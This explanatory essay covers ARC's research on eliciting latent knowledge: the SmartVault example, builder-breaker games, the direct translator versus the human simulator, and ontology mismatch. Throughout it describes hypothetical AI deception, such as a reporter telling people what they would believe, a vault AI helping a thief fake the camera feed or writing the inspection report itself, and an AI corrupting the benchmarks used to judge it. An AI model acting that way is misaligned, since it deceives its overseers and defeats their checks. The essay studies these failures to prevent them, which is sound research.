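# Builder-breaker counterexample games as a substitute for experiments on eliciting what AI models know

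## What is latent knowledge, and why was there no model to test it on?

Eliciting latent knowledge is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. A model's latent knowledge is what it has worked out in order to do its task but does not show in its ordinary output. Elicitation means getting the model to report that knowledge truthfully. The problem arises because people judge the answers used to train models, and when they cannot tell what is true, a model may learn to give the answer they would believe instead of the one it has worked out.

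The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation founded by Paul Christiano, set out the problem in December 2021. It had no model to test solutions on, so its researchers worked on paper, using a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train a model to answer truthfully and a "breaker" describes a possible world where the proposal fails. How far this game can replace experiments depends on what the missing experiments would have had to involve, which is easiest to see in ARC's own example.

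### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and a vast array of sensors and actuators. The actuators can stop even a very sophisticated robbery if they are used in the right combination. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so leaves that to an AI.

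This AI is built around a predictor, which takes in what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch some of these forecast videos and judge how good each outcome looks. Another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks for an action sequence whose forecast video looks good. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the plan itself, and a plan too intricate for the owner to follow may stop thieves who would otherwise outwit the owner.

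People judge a plan by the video, which shows a diamond at the end whether the plan keeps the diamond safe, swaps it for a fake, or lets a thief take it and feeds the camera a false picture. Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. Alexander adds that the thief doesn't need to outwit the AI. The AI might easily be able to stop him, but training has rewarded it only for good ratings, and helping with the photograph also gets a good rating.

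Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras, perhaps including some that watch each other, but they don't think this is enough. Extra sensors may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and an owner who keeps adding them is in an arms race with their own security system. They treat a human inspector as another sensor. In the case that worries them most, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

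The story works without diamonds, as long as there is a gap between what people see and what they care about, and a system that picks plans based on what people will see. Christiano had told much the same story earlier that year in *My research methodology* (2021). In one of his variants, an AI designs a computing cluster and corrupts the benchmarks its makers use to judge the design.

### In what sense the predictor knows

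Suppose the search finds a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a false picture, and the predictor correctly forecasts the resulting video. From the moment of the tampering, the video depends on the false picture and no longer on what happens in the room. Christiano and colleagues infer that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it could not have forecast the rest of the video.

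One correct video prediction does not show that the predictor knows about the theft. A predictor that had learned to forecast a diamond whatever the plan would also get this video right, without having registered any theft. ARC's researchers do not formally define knowledge, but they list informal signs of it that rule out such a predictor. Some feature of the predictor's internal computation should vary reliably with the fact in question, here the diamond's location, and that link should be part of the reason its forecasts are accurate. The model should also understand how people use the relevant words, so that a false answer cannot be explained by its misunderstanding "diamond" or "room".

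They do not claim that knowledge always requires these signs, and they say they do not know how to test for them in an arbitrary case. This matters little in a thought experiment, because whoever invents the example also decides what happens inside the predictor, but researchers experimenting on a real model would have to find that out.

ARC also limits itself to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room. This is a question about the outside world that any owner understands, even if the events that led to the theft are obscure. The owner could reject the plan on a truthful "no" alone, without asking whether the AI is "lying" or what it is "trying" to do, and without learning how the tampering worked.

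### Two reporters, one question

To get such answers, ARC proposes adding a reporter to the predictor. A neural network can have several "heads", final parts that turn the same internal computation into different kinds of output. The predictor already has a head that produces video. The reporter is a second head, which takes a question in ordinary language and answers it using what the predictor has computed. People can train it on situations they fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any attempt at tampering is obvious. The hope is that it will also answer truthfully in situations they don't understand.

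Now put one question to the reporter about the plan with the false picture: is the diamond in the room?

The *direct translator* answers "no". It finds whatever in the predictor's computation corresponds to the diamond's position and puts that into human terms. The *human simulator* answers "yes". It works out what a person would believe after seeing the same video and list of actions, and answers with that. ARC wants the direct translator. If training produces the human simulator instead, the owner has the same problem as before, because the search still favours plans good enough to fool a person.

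In every situation that people understand completely, both reporters give the same answer, so training on those situations doesn't favour either one. Labelling mistakes can make training favour the human simulator. The labels come from people, and if a labeller is wrong about a video, the human simulator reproduces the error and scores better than the direct translator, whose correct answer is marked wrong.

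### Bayes nets and regularizers

Christiano and colleagues picture both the predictor and the people as reasoning with Bayes nets, in order to say more exactly how the two reporters differ. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it directly. Each variable has a rule that gives the probabilities of its values once the values of the variables pointing to it are fixed. Someone who observes some of the variables can then work out the probabilities of the rest. Seeing wet grass, for instance, raises the probability that it has rained and the probability that someone has left the sprinkler on.

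The predictor fixes the nodes in its net for the first part of the video and the actions, then infers the others, including the second part of the video. The owner's net has different nodes. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, whose value is what occupies that point, while the owner has a single node for the diamond, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the owner's node to match. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor's net and infers everything else in the owner's net, as the owner would.

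ARC's researchers acknowledge that a large neural network is unlikely to compute anything so tidy. They use the tidy case because they can see exactly what each reporter does in it, and because it would be odd for a sound method to fail just because the predictor reasoned in an orderly way. When ARC announced the work, it described the core difficulty in the same terms, as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

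If both reporters fit the data equally well, something else must determine which one training produces. Training usually adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. A regularizer adds a penalty to the loss, for example on complexity, so training favors the reporter with the smaller penalty when two give equally good answers. ARC expects ordinary regularizers to rule out bizarre solutions, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". The human simulator is harder to rule out because predicting what people will say is a natural way to match labels that people wrote.

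### Worst case and average case

We can judge a reporter by the average case, which is how often it answers truthfully over a given set of situations, or by the worst case, which is whether it hides what the predictor knows in any plausible situation. A single failure in a million trials barely changes the average, but it disproves a claim that the reporter is truthful in the worst case.

ARC set out to solve the worst case. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris answers the usual complaint that this approach is needlessly pessimistic with the example of cryptographers, who design their methods as though an eavesdropper read every message, even though they know that usually nobody is listening. A method that withstands a constant eavesdropper also works when there is none, but the reverse does not hold. ARC's stance is close to this. When it later offered prizes for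 solutions, it wrote that the failures it had in mind "may or may not come up in practice".

Shlegeris also warns against confusing this argument with a different one. If something is optimising against a safeguard, a rare weakness is as bad as a common one, because the optimiser will search for it. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network to reduce its loss, does not optimise against the safeguard in that sense. If half of the models it might arrive at were safe, it would have an even chance of producing a safe one.

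Both situations occur in the vault. The search over plans does probe every weakness, since a plan that fools the owner looks as good as one that protects the diamond. But whether training produces a human simulator depends on how readily gradient descent finds one, which can't be inferred from the fact that a human simulator could get a perfect training score. Here ARC has to rely on the cryptographer's argument that a method should not depend on luck if it can avoid doing so.

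The method's notion of the worst case is also looser than the one in computer science. An algorithms researcher can write down every vertex and edge of a graph on which a procedure runs slowly. Christiano concedes in *My research methodology* that nobody can specify a story about the world that completely, so judgments about what counts as a hard case are less well grounded. He thinks the difference is usually one of degree, because theorists seldom need to write out the full graph either.

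### The missing experiment

The experiment is simple in outline. Researchers would take a model that has worked out things its human labellers cannot check, train a reporter on the questions the labellers can check, ask the reporter the other questions, and compare its answers with the truth. They would need a model that really does know more than the labellers, and a source other than the model for the correct answers, or ground truth. These requirements are hard to meet together, because the further a model's knowledge goes beyond what people can find out, the harder it is for anyone to mark its answers.

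Christiano had proposed a way around the second demand earlier in 2021, in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. He suggested using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, which had learned to predict text in both English and French. Suppose the trainers can grade its answers about French grammar and the literal meanings of words, but not about tone. They train it on questions about grammar and literal meaning, then ask whether the writer of a French sentence sounds angry or sad. The model has presumably learned something about tone, since tone helps predict the next word. Bilingual speakers, whom the experimenter has kept out of that part of the training, can then judge whether its answers reflect what it has learned.

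This supplies the ground truth by pretending that people know less than they do. It does not meet the first demand, and Christiano did not think it did. He believed that telling people what they want to hear would eventually become a severe problem, but he did not expect it in systems like GPT-3, which he thought would fail in more mundane ways long before. Truthful answers about tone would therefore have been weak evidence that anyone had overcome the human simulator, since there might not have been one to overcome. He also worried that French was too easy a stand-in. A language model's training text contains plenty of honest explanations of French and presumably a much smaller amount of convincing nonsense about it, so honest answers may be easier to get about French than about matters no human understands. A model that played a game such as StarCraft and explained its play, without having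 read anything about the game, would have been a better test.

He still wanted people to run such experiments, and put the chance of a strongly positive result at about one half. But no model in 2021 was known to be like the predictor, with both knowledge that its makers could not check and a practised ability to predict what they would believe. This may not be true of later models.

### Why ARC did not wait

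Christiano and colleagues thought it was dangerous to wait for stronger models before running the experiment, because they feared there might not be long between when experiments became straightforward and when people urgently needed the answer. A method that relies on people catching an AI's tricks could work well until AI systems reached human level and fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. This argument depends on a guess about how fast AI would advance. If AI had advanced slowly past the human level, there would have been years to experiment on models that already showed the problem.

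ARC's researchers also had reasons that would hold even if suitable models existed. Thinking of a way a training strategy could fail is often quicker than seeing how it behaves in practice, and they reckoned they could examine many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement and test one. Since a worst-case method has to work in simple situations too, they could spend most of their time on toy cases like the vault, without having to guess what future AI would look like.

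Many machine-learning researchers were sceptical of this because they thought theory gets too little feedback from the world to correct its mistakes. ARC's researchers shared much of the concern. In *My research methodology*, Christiano put the chance at perhaps 50 per cent that there was no large theoretical insight to find and that only empirical work mattered. He wanted theory and experiment to proceed together, and expected the practical work to eventually dwarf the theory even if the theory succeeded. In the meantime, ARC needed another way to show researchers that an idea they liked was wrong, as a failed experiment would, and it used the breaker for this.

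## How is a round of the game played?

One researcher can play both builder and breaker. Christiano and colleagues divide a round into five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. The description covers how the predictor works inside and how the people who label the training data think.
3. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that world.
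4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may dispute the scenario. They can ask the breaker for more detail, then try to show that the details contradict each other or that training would find the wanted reporter after all.

If the builder's defence holds, the breaker has to find a new test case for the same strategy. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. In practice, ARC's researchers often go back to step 3 first so that the builder can revise the desired reporter, perhaps using an idea from the breaker's bad reporter.

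In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a defence of the kind in step 5. To attack an earlier strategy, he imagined an AI that predicts events by simulating the world in low-level physical detail. He then noticed that this was impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself. This saved the strategy temporarily, but he could repair the story and bring back the original difficulty by letting the AI model some parts of the world only approximately, while still using concepts that were lower-level than human ones or alien to humans.

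The game can end well in two ways. The builder may find a strategy that seems to work on paper, which researchers could then start testing in practice. Or the breaker may find a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes people doubt their intuition that the problem is soluble. In March 2021 Christiano put the chance of the first outcome at 25 to 50 per cent for the wider problem of stopping an AI from strategically deceiving its makers. Even then, he expected researchers to have no proof of safety, but at best some convincing arguments and several years of failing to find a plausible story in which the strategy goes wrong.

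### Older versions of the game

Theoretical computer scientists often work like this when they don't know whether a task is possible. They look for an algorithm until they get stuck, then try to prove that none exists until they get stuck again. The problem that makes one algorithm fail may make every algorithm fail, and a gap in the attempted proof may suggest an algorithm that works.

Christiano had theoretical computer science in mind when he set out his method. He described his research as alternating between devising a plausible algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He compared the story to the vague hard case a theorist usually starts with, such as a graph made of two dense clusters with only two edges between them. His best precedent for working without exact definitions is early cryptography. Cryptographers began with stories about how someone might learn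 a secret, and only gradually arrived at formal notions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an encrypted message reveals nothing useful about its contents. He admits that most theoretical computer science moves past this stage quickly, whereas his own work was still in it.

By December ARC had narrowed the method to strategies for training a reporter and had named the two sides the builder and the breaker. Its researchers also said the method was related to Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, wrote in 2015. Yudkowsky argues that an AI may behave well until its abilities pass some threshold and badly after that. In some of these cases the AI forms no bad intention beforehand, so even someone who could read its thoughts would see nothing wrong. People therefore have to work out the problem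 in advance, because they will miss it if they rely on observation.

ARC makes a weaker claim, in that its researchers don't say their method is necessary for aligning powerful AI. They are more interested in how to do research from day to day than in the philosophy behind it, and more willing to accept "weird" counterexamples, which seem plausible but unlikely.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, observes in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that philosophers have always worked this way to some extent. He finds it more useful to think of the game as cooperative, since both players want the same thing. ARC's researchers do cooperate in at least one way. They usually begin with a loose idea that could lead to many strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. If that proves hard, the builder adds details to make the breaker's job easier.

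### What the breaker has to show

To win, the breaker must describe a case in which the model understands the question, the reporter's answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong.

If a model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about diamonds and rooms, it understands the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" well enough.

The question should concern something concrete and the case should be typical, so that the answer is unambiguously wrong. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original has plainly stolen it. If someone replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years, people could argue about whether it had been stolen, so ARC would not use that case. ARC also would not use a case about miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, because labellers who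 believed in miasma would have too vague an idea of it for anyone to say definitely when the AI had misreported it.

An AI with unfamiliar concepts is still expected to answer ordinary questions. ARC's researchers imagine one that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no concept of a lasting object. When asked whether a chair is the one someone was sitting on a minute ago, the AI should say yes if nobody has touched it. If somebody has secretly replaced the chair with an identical one, the AI would be clearly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

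The best evidence that the model knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts an event's visible consequences but answers that the event did not happen.

The breaker can also win by showing that a strategy isn't competitive. ARC compares each strategy with an "unaligned benchmark", the model and training procedure that someone would use if they didn't care about honest answers. The builder may add a way of answering questions and change how training works. But training must use only a little more computation than the benchmark needs, and the finished model must run about as fast and do its original job about as well. ARC requires this because it expects people to have strong incentives to build the more efficient system, even if a safer one exists. Christiano noted that arguments on paper might show that the extra computation is bounded without showing whether the safe system needs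 1.01 times as much or 101 times as much, which someone would have to measure.

### How precise a story has to be

ARC's researchers rarely write out a strategy or a counterexample in full, but they require both players to be able to make any step more precise on request. They compare this to how mathematicians write informal proofs that they expect they could formalize. If a breaker tries to make a vague counterexample precise and can't, that suggests their intuition was wrong.

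To show that the SmartVault story could pass such a test, they rebuilt it in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The predictor has learned these rules. It gives a probability to each possible history of the grid and rules out those that don't fit what it has observed.

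The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing counts with objects they have learned to recognise. One of these, which they call "D", has a size of five and moves diagonally. Someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator matches "D" to the actual pattern of cells behind it, then adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there at that time. The human simulator works out the counts people would see and reports the probability they would then give to a D being there.

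ARC's researchers wrote both reporters as short programs, so nobody can object that the distinction between them is too vague to mean anything.

### The first round

The builder first proposes training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence, which is what most people would try first. Christiano had discussed this plan earlier in 2021 in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, using the example of an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, he wants it to mention the merger. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, he had the impression that many of those who were optimistic about alignment expected some strategy to make capable models generalize in this honest way.

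In the vault, these are questions about a weak AI's plans, where any tampering is easy to spot. It is reasonable to hope that the reporter will then answer truthfully about harder plans too, because the predictor already represents what is happening, and translating that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

In the breaker's test case, the predictor and the people reason with different Bayes nets. Christiano had worked out a formal version of this case in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, also from 2021. In it, s′ is a history of events as the AI represents it, and s is a history as a person represents it. O′(s′) is the video that s′ would produce, and O(s) is the video that a person would expect from s.

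The builder wants a reporter that uses a map c, which turns each of the AI's histories into the matching human one. This is the direct translator. The breaker points out that training could produce a reporter that uses another map instead:

c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

P stands for the probabilities a person would assign. The formula amounts to working out what video the AI's history would produce, then what a person who saw it would believe had happened. A reporter that does this is called the human simulator.

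Let REAL′ be a history in which the diamond stays in place, and FAKE′ one in which a thief takes it and leaves the camera showing a perfect false picture. The map c turns REAL′ into "the diamond is safe" and FAKE′ into "the camera is lying". But both histories produce the same video, so c\* has to give both the same description, "the diamond is safe". When the tampering is clumsy, the video shows it and the two maps agree.

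| What happens | Does training include it? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers undetectably | No | No | Yes |

The builder can now object, but arguing that real predictors are messier than Bayes nets won't help, because the test case is logically consistent and physically possible. The builder needs a reason to think that training would produce the direct translator, and the strategy doesn't provide one.

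The breaker hasn't shown that training would settle on the human simulator either. ARC's researchers say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. Christiano suggested that the human simulator might be the simpler of the two because it doesn't need the map c, which could be very complicated, but he wasn't very confident of this. The baseline strategy might therefore work in practice, but ARC's researchers still count this as a defeat for the builder because they want an argument that the strategy won't fail, and nobody has given one.

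### One wrong label

Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no questions with correct labels, and the loss is the fraction of the reporter's answers that differ from the labels. The direct translator and the human simulator both match every label, so both have a loss of 0. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish them, and adding a million more questions of the same kind wouldn't change that.

Now suppose one labeller watches a video in which a thief has swapped the diamond for a very good fake. The labeller is fooled and writes that the diamond is there. The human simulator predicts this mistake and gives the same answer, so its loss is still 0. The direct translator says the diamond is gone. This counts as an error, so its loss rises to 1/10,000, or 0.0001. Training now favors the human simulator, even though the direct translator gave the correct answer.

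This only happens if the human simulator can predict the mistake. If the labeller sees that the diamond has gone but presses the wrong key, both reporters answer "no" and both lose 0.0001. Yudkowsky argues in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* that even an accident like this can favour a model that knows enough about how the labels were produced. In his example, one person puts objects in front of an AI's webcam and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. One day she slips on a banana peel and presses the button when the object is a scarf. Neither a theory about strawberries nor a theory about what she thinks they look like explains that label. The AI would predict the labels best by taking account of banana peels on the floor, and ultimately of anything that makes the button go down.

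The more examples the reporter needs, the more careful the labellers have to be. If they make one such mistake in every 10,000 answers on average, a set of 10,000 has only about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. At one mistake in 100,000, the chance is about 90 per cent. ARC's researchers think that if 10,000 examples were enough, the builder could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. They also consider a training set of a billion examples, where the rate would have to be around one in a billion.

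ARC suggests that the builder could stop asking the reporter to match a person's answer exactly, and penalise an answer only when a person judges it unambiguously worse than some alternative. This removes errors that come from arbitrary choices or guessing, but not the error in the vault example, where the labeller was sure of a falsehood. To address that error, ARC suggests training another AI to point out ways the labeller could be wrong. If it raised enough doubt that the labeller gave no judgement, the direct translator would escape the penalty, even if the labeller wasn't convinced of the truth. The builder could also look for the few examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter's behaviour, and have people check those again or discard them.

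Yudkowsky treats labelling errors as more central. He thinks that as an AI becomes more intelligent, the best predictor of the labels will always include the person who presses the button, though he does not think the problem is impossible to manage in machine learning. ARC's researchers set labelling errors aside for two reasons. First, the baseline strategy cannot choose between the reporters even when the labels are perfect. Second, a strategy that preferred the direct translator on perfect data would probably survive a few mistakes. In the example above, a regularizer that penalised the human simulator by just over 0.0001 more than the direct translator would outweigh the wrong label. Nobody can say how large this margin would be until someone finds such a strategy, so in later rounds ARC mostly lets the builder assume that the labels are correct.

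## Can better training data secure honest answers?

The baseline strategy failed because a reporter could match every label by predicting what people would believe. An obvious repair is to add training examples in which the video fools people but the builder can learn the truth another way. The direct translator would answer these correctly, while the human simulator would not. Christiano and colleagues tried three ways of collecting such data, each designed to get past the breaker's previous counterexample.

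### Labels from the person who did the tampering

The builder asks a trusted person, the operator, to work the vault's actuators by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage. The operator is no cleverer than the observers but has an easier job. They decide what they want to happen and choose actions to bring it about, so they don't have to work out from the video what they did.

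Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and bases a plan on number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is working. If each observer checked three vulnerabilities at random, 97 in 100 would miss number 9. The operator labels the diamond as gone, so a reporter that predicts the observer's answer is now wrong. The direct translator is right, although it will sometimes be marked wrong because an operator has thought of something that fools even the predictor.

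The breaker replies with a reporter that still reasons with human concepts, but does so as well as it can instead of copying any actual observer. Like an observer patient enough to check all hundred vulnerabilities, it finds number 9 and matches the operator's label. The reporter only has to spot the operator's tampering whenever the predictor does, so the breaker doesn't need perfect reasoning of this kind, which would take an impossible amount of computation.

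ARC's researchers give a reason to expect this. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the hacked camera will show a diamond, it must have inferred that the operator used vulnerability 9. A person thought of that vulnerability, so a reporter that searches hard enough using human concepts should find it too. If the predictor misses the tampering, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer, because it can translate only what the predictor has inferred. In both cases, the direct translator does no better in training than the reporter that uses human concepts.

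The two reporters give different answers once the vault's AI finds an attack no human could have thought of. In ARC's example, the attack relies on a fact about transistors that people don't know, and it corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. Checking every vulnerability on the human list doesn't reveal the attack, so one reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

A human operator could only have carried out the transistor attack by accident, which is extremely unlikely. Christiano and colleagues grant that a good reasoner would therefore find the situation suspicious, but point out that the reporter's training will not have included anything so improbable, so it may not react sensibly. They add that the most likely explanation could be that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now choosing the actions, which would be worse than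 an accident.

The builder could reject this counterexample by finding training cases where the predictor recognises the tampering but a reporter using human concepts would need far too much computation to do so. Encryption shows how large such a difference in computation can be. Someone who encrypts a message knows what it says, while an equally clever observer might need an astronomically long time to find out. But encryption might defeat the predictor as well, and then the direct translator would have no advantage. ARC had no set of cases that would defeat only the bad reporter, though it couldn't rule one out.

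### Assistants that explain

If people lack the concept they need, the builder can try to teach it to them. ARC uses "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their picture of the world, such as reading books, going to school and running experiments. Science at its usual pace might not keep up with an AI that learns very quickly, so the builder trains AI assistants to speed up science.

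The assistants might be dishonest too, and researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this. In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges between them. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants. A new AI then learns to give the combined answer, so that it can help with even harder questions. Both methods rely on breaking a task down until a person can check the smallest pieces.

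Nobody had fully worked out either method, but ARC let the builder assume that both methods succeed and that the assistants honestly describe what they find. Christiano had already looked for obstacles to these methods, and he thought the most severe obstacles would remain even if everything else about the methods worked.

With this help, operators learn about the transistor effect, use it to attack the camera, and label the results correctly. A reporter restricted to the old human concepts gets these examples wrong.

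The breaker's next counterexample is that the assistants may need more computation than gradient descent to acquire the same knowledge. Gradient descent found the predictor's Bayes net because the net explained the training data well, whether or not anyone could follow it. The assistants can only add what people understand, so there is no obvious reason why the two processes should need the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues ask the reader to compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would take much more computation to train.

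The strategy has to be competitive, which limits how much computation it can use. Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, explaining everything it has learned would take 1,000, and the builder can use only 10. Most of the predictor's knowledge will then go unexplained. The bad reporter reasons as well as it can with the best concepts that people could learn with those 10 units. As far as people and their assistants can tell, all its answers in training are correct. The reporter fails when the vault's AI uses something they haven't learned.

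Christiano had told a more detailed version of this story in *My research methodology*. In it, an AI searches through many possible models of the physical world and selects a good one. The search is far more complex than anything the trained AI does to answer a single question, and it produces too many intermediate results for the AI to memorise, so there is no apparent way to divide it into pieces that an assistant could handle.

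Nobody has shown that explanation takes this many resources. The AlphaFold comparison is an intuition, and ARC gives no figures for either system. The builder could defeat the counterexample by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn, using similar resources. Christiano and colleagues say this would be a legitimate move, but they don't see how the builder would make it. The breaker could say "no" whenever the builder asked whether people could learn about some feature of the world by some method, and it is unclear how the builder could catch the breaker in a contradiction. This makes the round less satisfying than the previous one, because the breaker can hold the position without describing the knowledge that people fail to acquire.

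### Adopting the best model

Gradient descent is good at finding predictive models, so people might use something like it to improve their own. This is the idea behind imitative generalization. The builder searches directly for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people make the best predictions, rather than waiting for science to produce a better model of the world.

Call a proposed change Z, and let x₁ to xₙ be what n training videos went on to show. The search looks for the Z with the highest score:

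score(Z) = log P(Z) + log P(x₁ | Z) + … + log P(xₙ | Z)

P(Z) is the probability people assign to the change before they look at the videos. P(x₁ | Z) is the probability they would have assigned to the first video's outcome if they had accepted Z. A second model learns to imitate these predictions, so that people don't have to assess every candidate themselves. After the search, a person adopts the winning change, with help from AI assistants if it is too large to take in, then operates the vault and labels the footage.

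If this method works, people get the best Bayes net that anyone could find with the compute used to train the predictor, including parts that science would not have reached with the same compute. They can use it to label attacks that the assistants had no time to explain, which the previous round's reporter gets wrong. ARC considers the method even more speculative than debate or amplification, but again lets the builder assume that the technical difficulties can be overcome.

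The builder hopes that the winning change will add facts about transistors without changing familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". The breaker's counterexample is that the best Bayes net may not contain those concepts. This is ontology mismatch, where the model's basic concepts don't correspond to human ones. People who adopted such a net could predict the video extremely well, but they could label only what the camera showed, not whether the diamond was in the room. The net might also keep a node called "diamond" but change its meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

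The formula helps explain why this could happen. The low-level simulation that Christiano imagined in *My research methodology* describes the world in terms of atoms and reads the camera's data directly from the simulated computer. Let L be a statement about which arrangements of atoms are diamonds. Adding L to Z changes the first term of the score from log P(Z) to log P(Z) + log P(L | Z). If people who accept Z give L a probability of 1 in 1,000, the score falls by about 6.9, using natural logarithms. The other terms stay the same, because the model was already predicting the video without using the concept of a diamond. Even if people were certain of L, adding it would not raise the score. Christiano thought this problem broke the most obvious versions of the method, but that there were many obvious ways to try to fix it.

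Each counterexample works against more training strategies than the one before. The reporter that checks all hundred vulnerabilities also passes the baseline strategy's training, and the reporter that uses everything the assistants could teach also passes the operator's test. Ontology mismatch is even more general, because it can leave the builder with no labels for the questions that matter, however well people can predict the video.

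This problem was hard to see in the baseline round. The predictor and the people already had different Bayes nets, but the trouble seemed to be that the labellers knew too little. Only after ARC gave the builder honest assistants and a successful search did it become clear that people might match the predictor's forecasts and still not know where the diamond was. ARC calls finding the correspondence between the two sets of concepts "ontology identification". Its researchers were unsure whether this made up 50 or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

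### An older problem

The earliest account of this problem that ARC knew of was *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). De Blanc imagines an agent that aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the motion of atoms. When the agent replaces its classical physics with a quantum model that may not include atoms, it is no longer clear what its goal means.

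De Blanc proposed translating between the old model and the new one with two maps, one in each direction. The maps should let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible, both in how its states change after an action and in the agent's sensor readings. In a small test, an agent believed it was in a corridor with four positions and wanted to stand at the right-hand end. It then learned that there were five. The best maps the program found matched the ends of the corridor correctly and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

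In the vault, the same method could produce the human simulator. Translating undetectable tampering as "the diamond is safe" better reproduces what a person would expect to see than translating it as "someone has tampered with the camera", so Christiano and colleagues conclude that the method would choose the wrong translation. They don't consider this a mistake by de Blanc, who called the method ad hoc and never said it would work in the worst case.

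### How likely is a mismatch?

The clearest examples of such a mismatch come from physics, where people might think about solid objects while an AI thinks about atoms. ARC's researchers don't think a mismatch of this kind is very likely. If one did occur, they would expect scientists to have an unusually good chance of keeping up, because people could study how the new structures give rise to the old ones.

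The mismatch could also go in the opposite direction. An AI might predict society from unfamiliar principles and never refer to what individual people believe or want. ARC worried most about messy cases that don't resemble human abstractions at all. In 2021 its researchers could recognise some of the structures inside large language models, but much of what they saw was unfamiliar. They thought these models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had yet identified, but also that models might become harder to understand as they grew more capable.

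The builder might argue that gradient descent is needed only for narrow subjects such as transistors, so people could keep their ordinary understanding of everything else. ARC does not rely on this argument because it wants a method that works even if the most useful models are broad and incomprehensible.

Even a correct translation would leave some things out. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano considers an AI that knows about tiny machines that people have no concept of. An honest report in human terms might omit the machines and suggest that people were in control when they weren't. He first thought this problem was severe but came to believe it was probably manageable, because events that people can't understand only matter if they have consequences that people can understand. For example, if the machines were altering people's brains to change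 their decisions, the AI could report that apparently random events in the brain all pushed towards the same result, without explaining how the machines worked.

### What would rule out a mismatch?

The builder can reject the third counterexample outright only by arguing that any sufficiently good predictor must contain the concepts people care about in some recoverable form. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result of this kind for certain concepts.

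Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a hidden variable that fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂, so that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. They prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be calculable from Bob's, whichever one he uses, exactly when it can also be calculated from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. They call such a variable a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an example, since two well-separated portions have the same temperature, and once it is known, the exact state of one portion gives no further information about the other.

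If Alice can work out her variable from either observable alone, it must be information that X₁ and X₂ share. All the information they share passes through Bob's variable, so his variable must determine hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so Alice can be sure that his variable determines hers only if she can work hers out from each observable alone. The result holds approximately when the conditions do.

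If "diamond" were a natural latent over things that people and the predictor forecast in the same way, it could not disappear from the predictor's model. But natural latents don't always exist. If X₂ is the vault footage after perfect tampering, nobody can tell from it whether the diamond is there, so the theorem gives no guarantee in the case the builder is worried about. The builder would have to choose other observables, perhaps measurements of the diamond from different sides, and show that people and the predictor agree about those.

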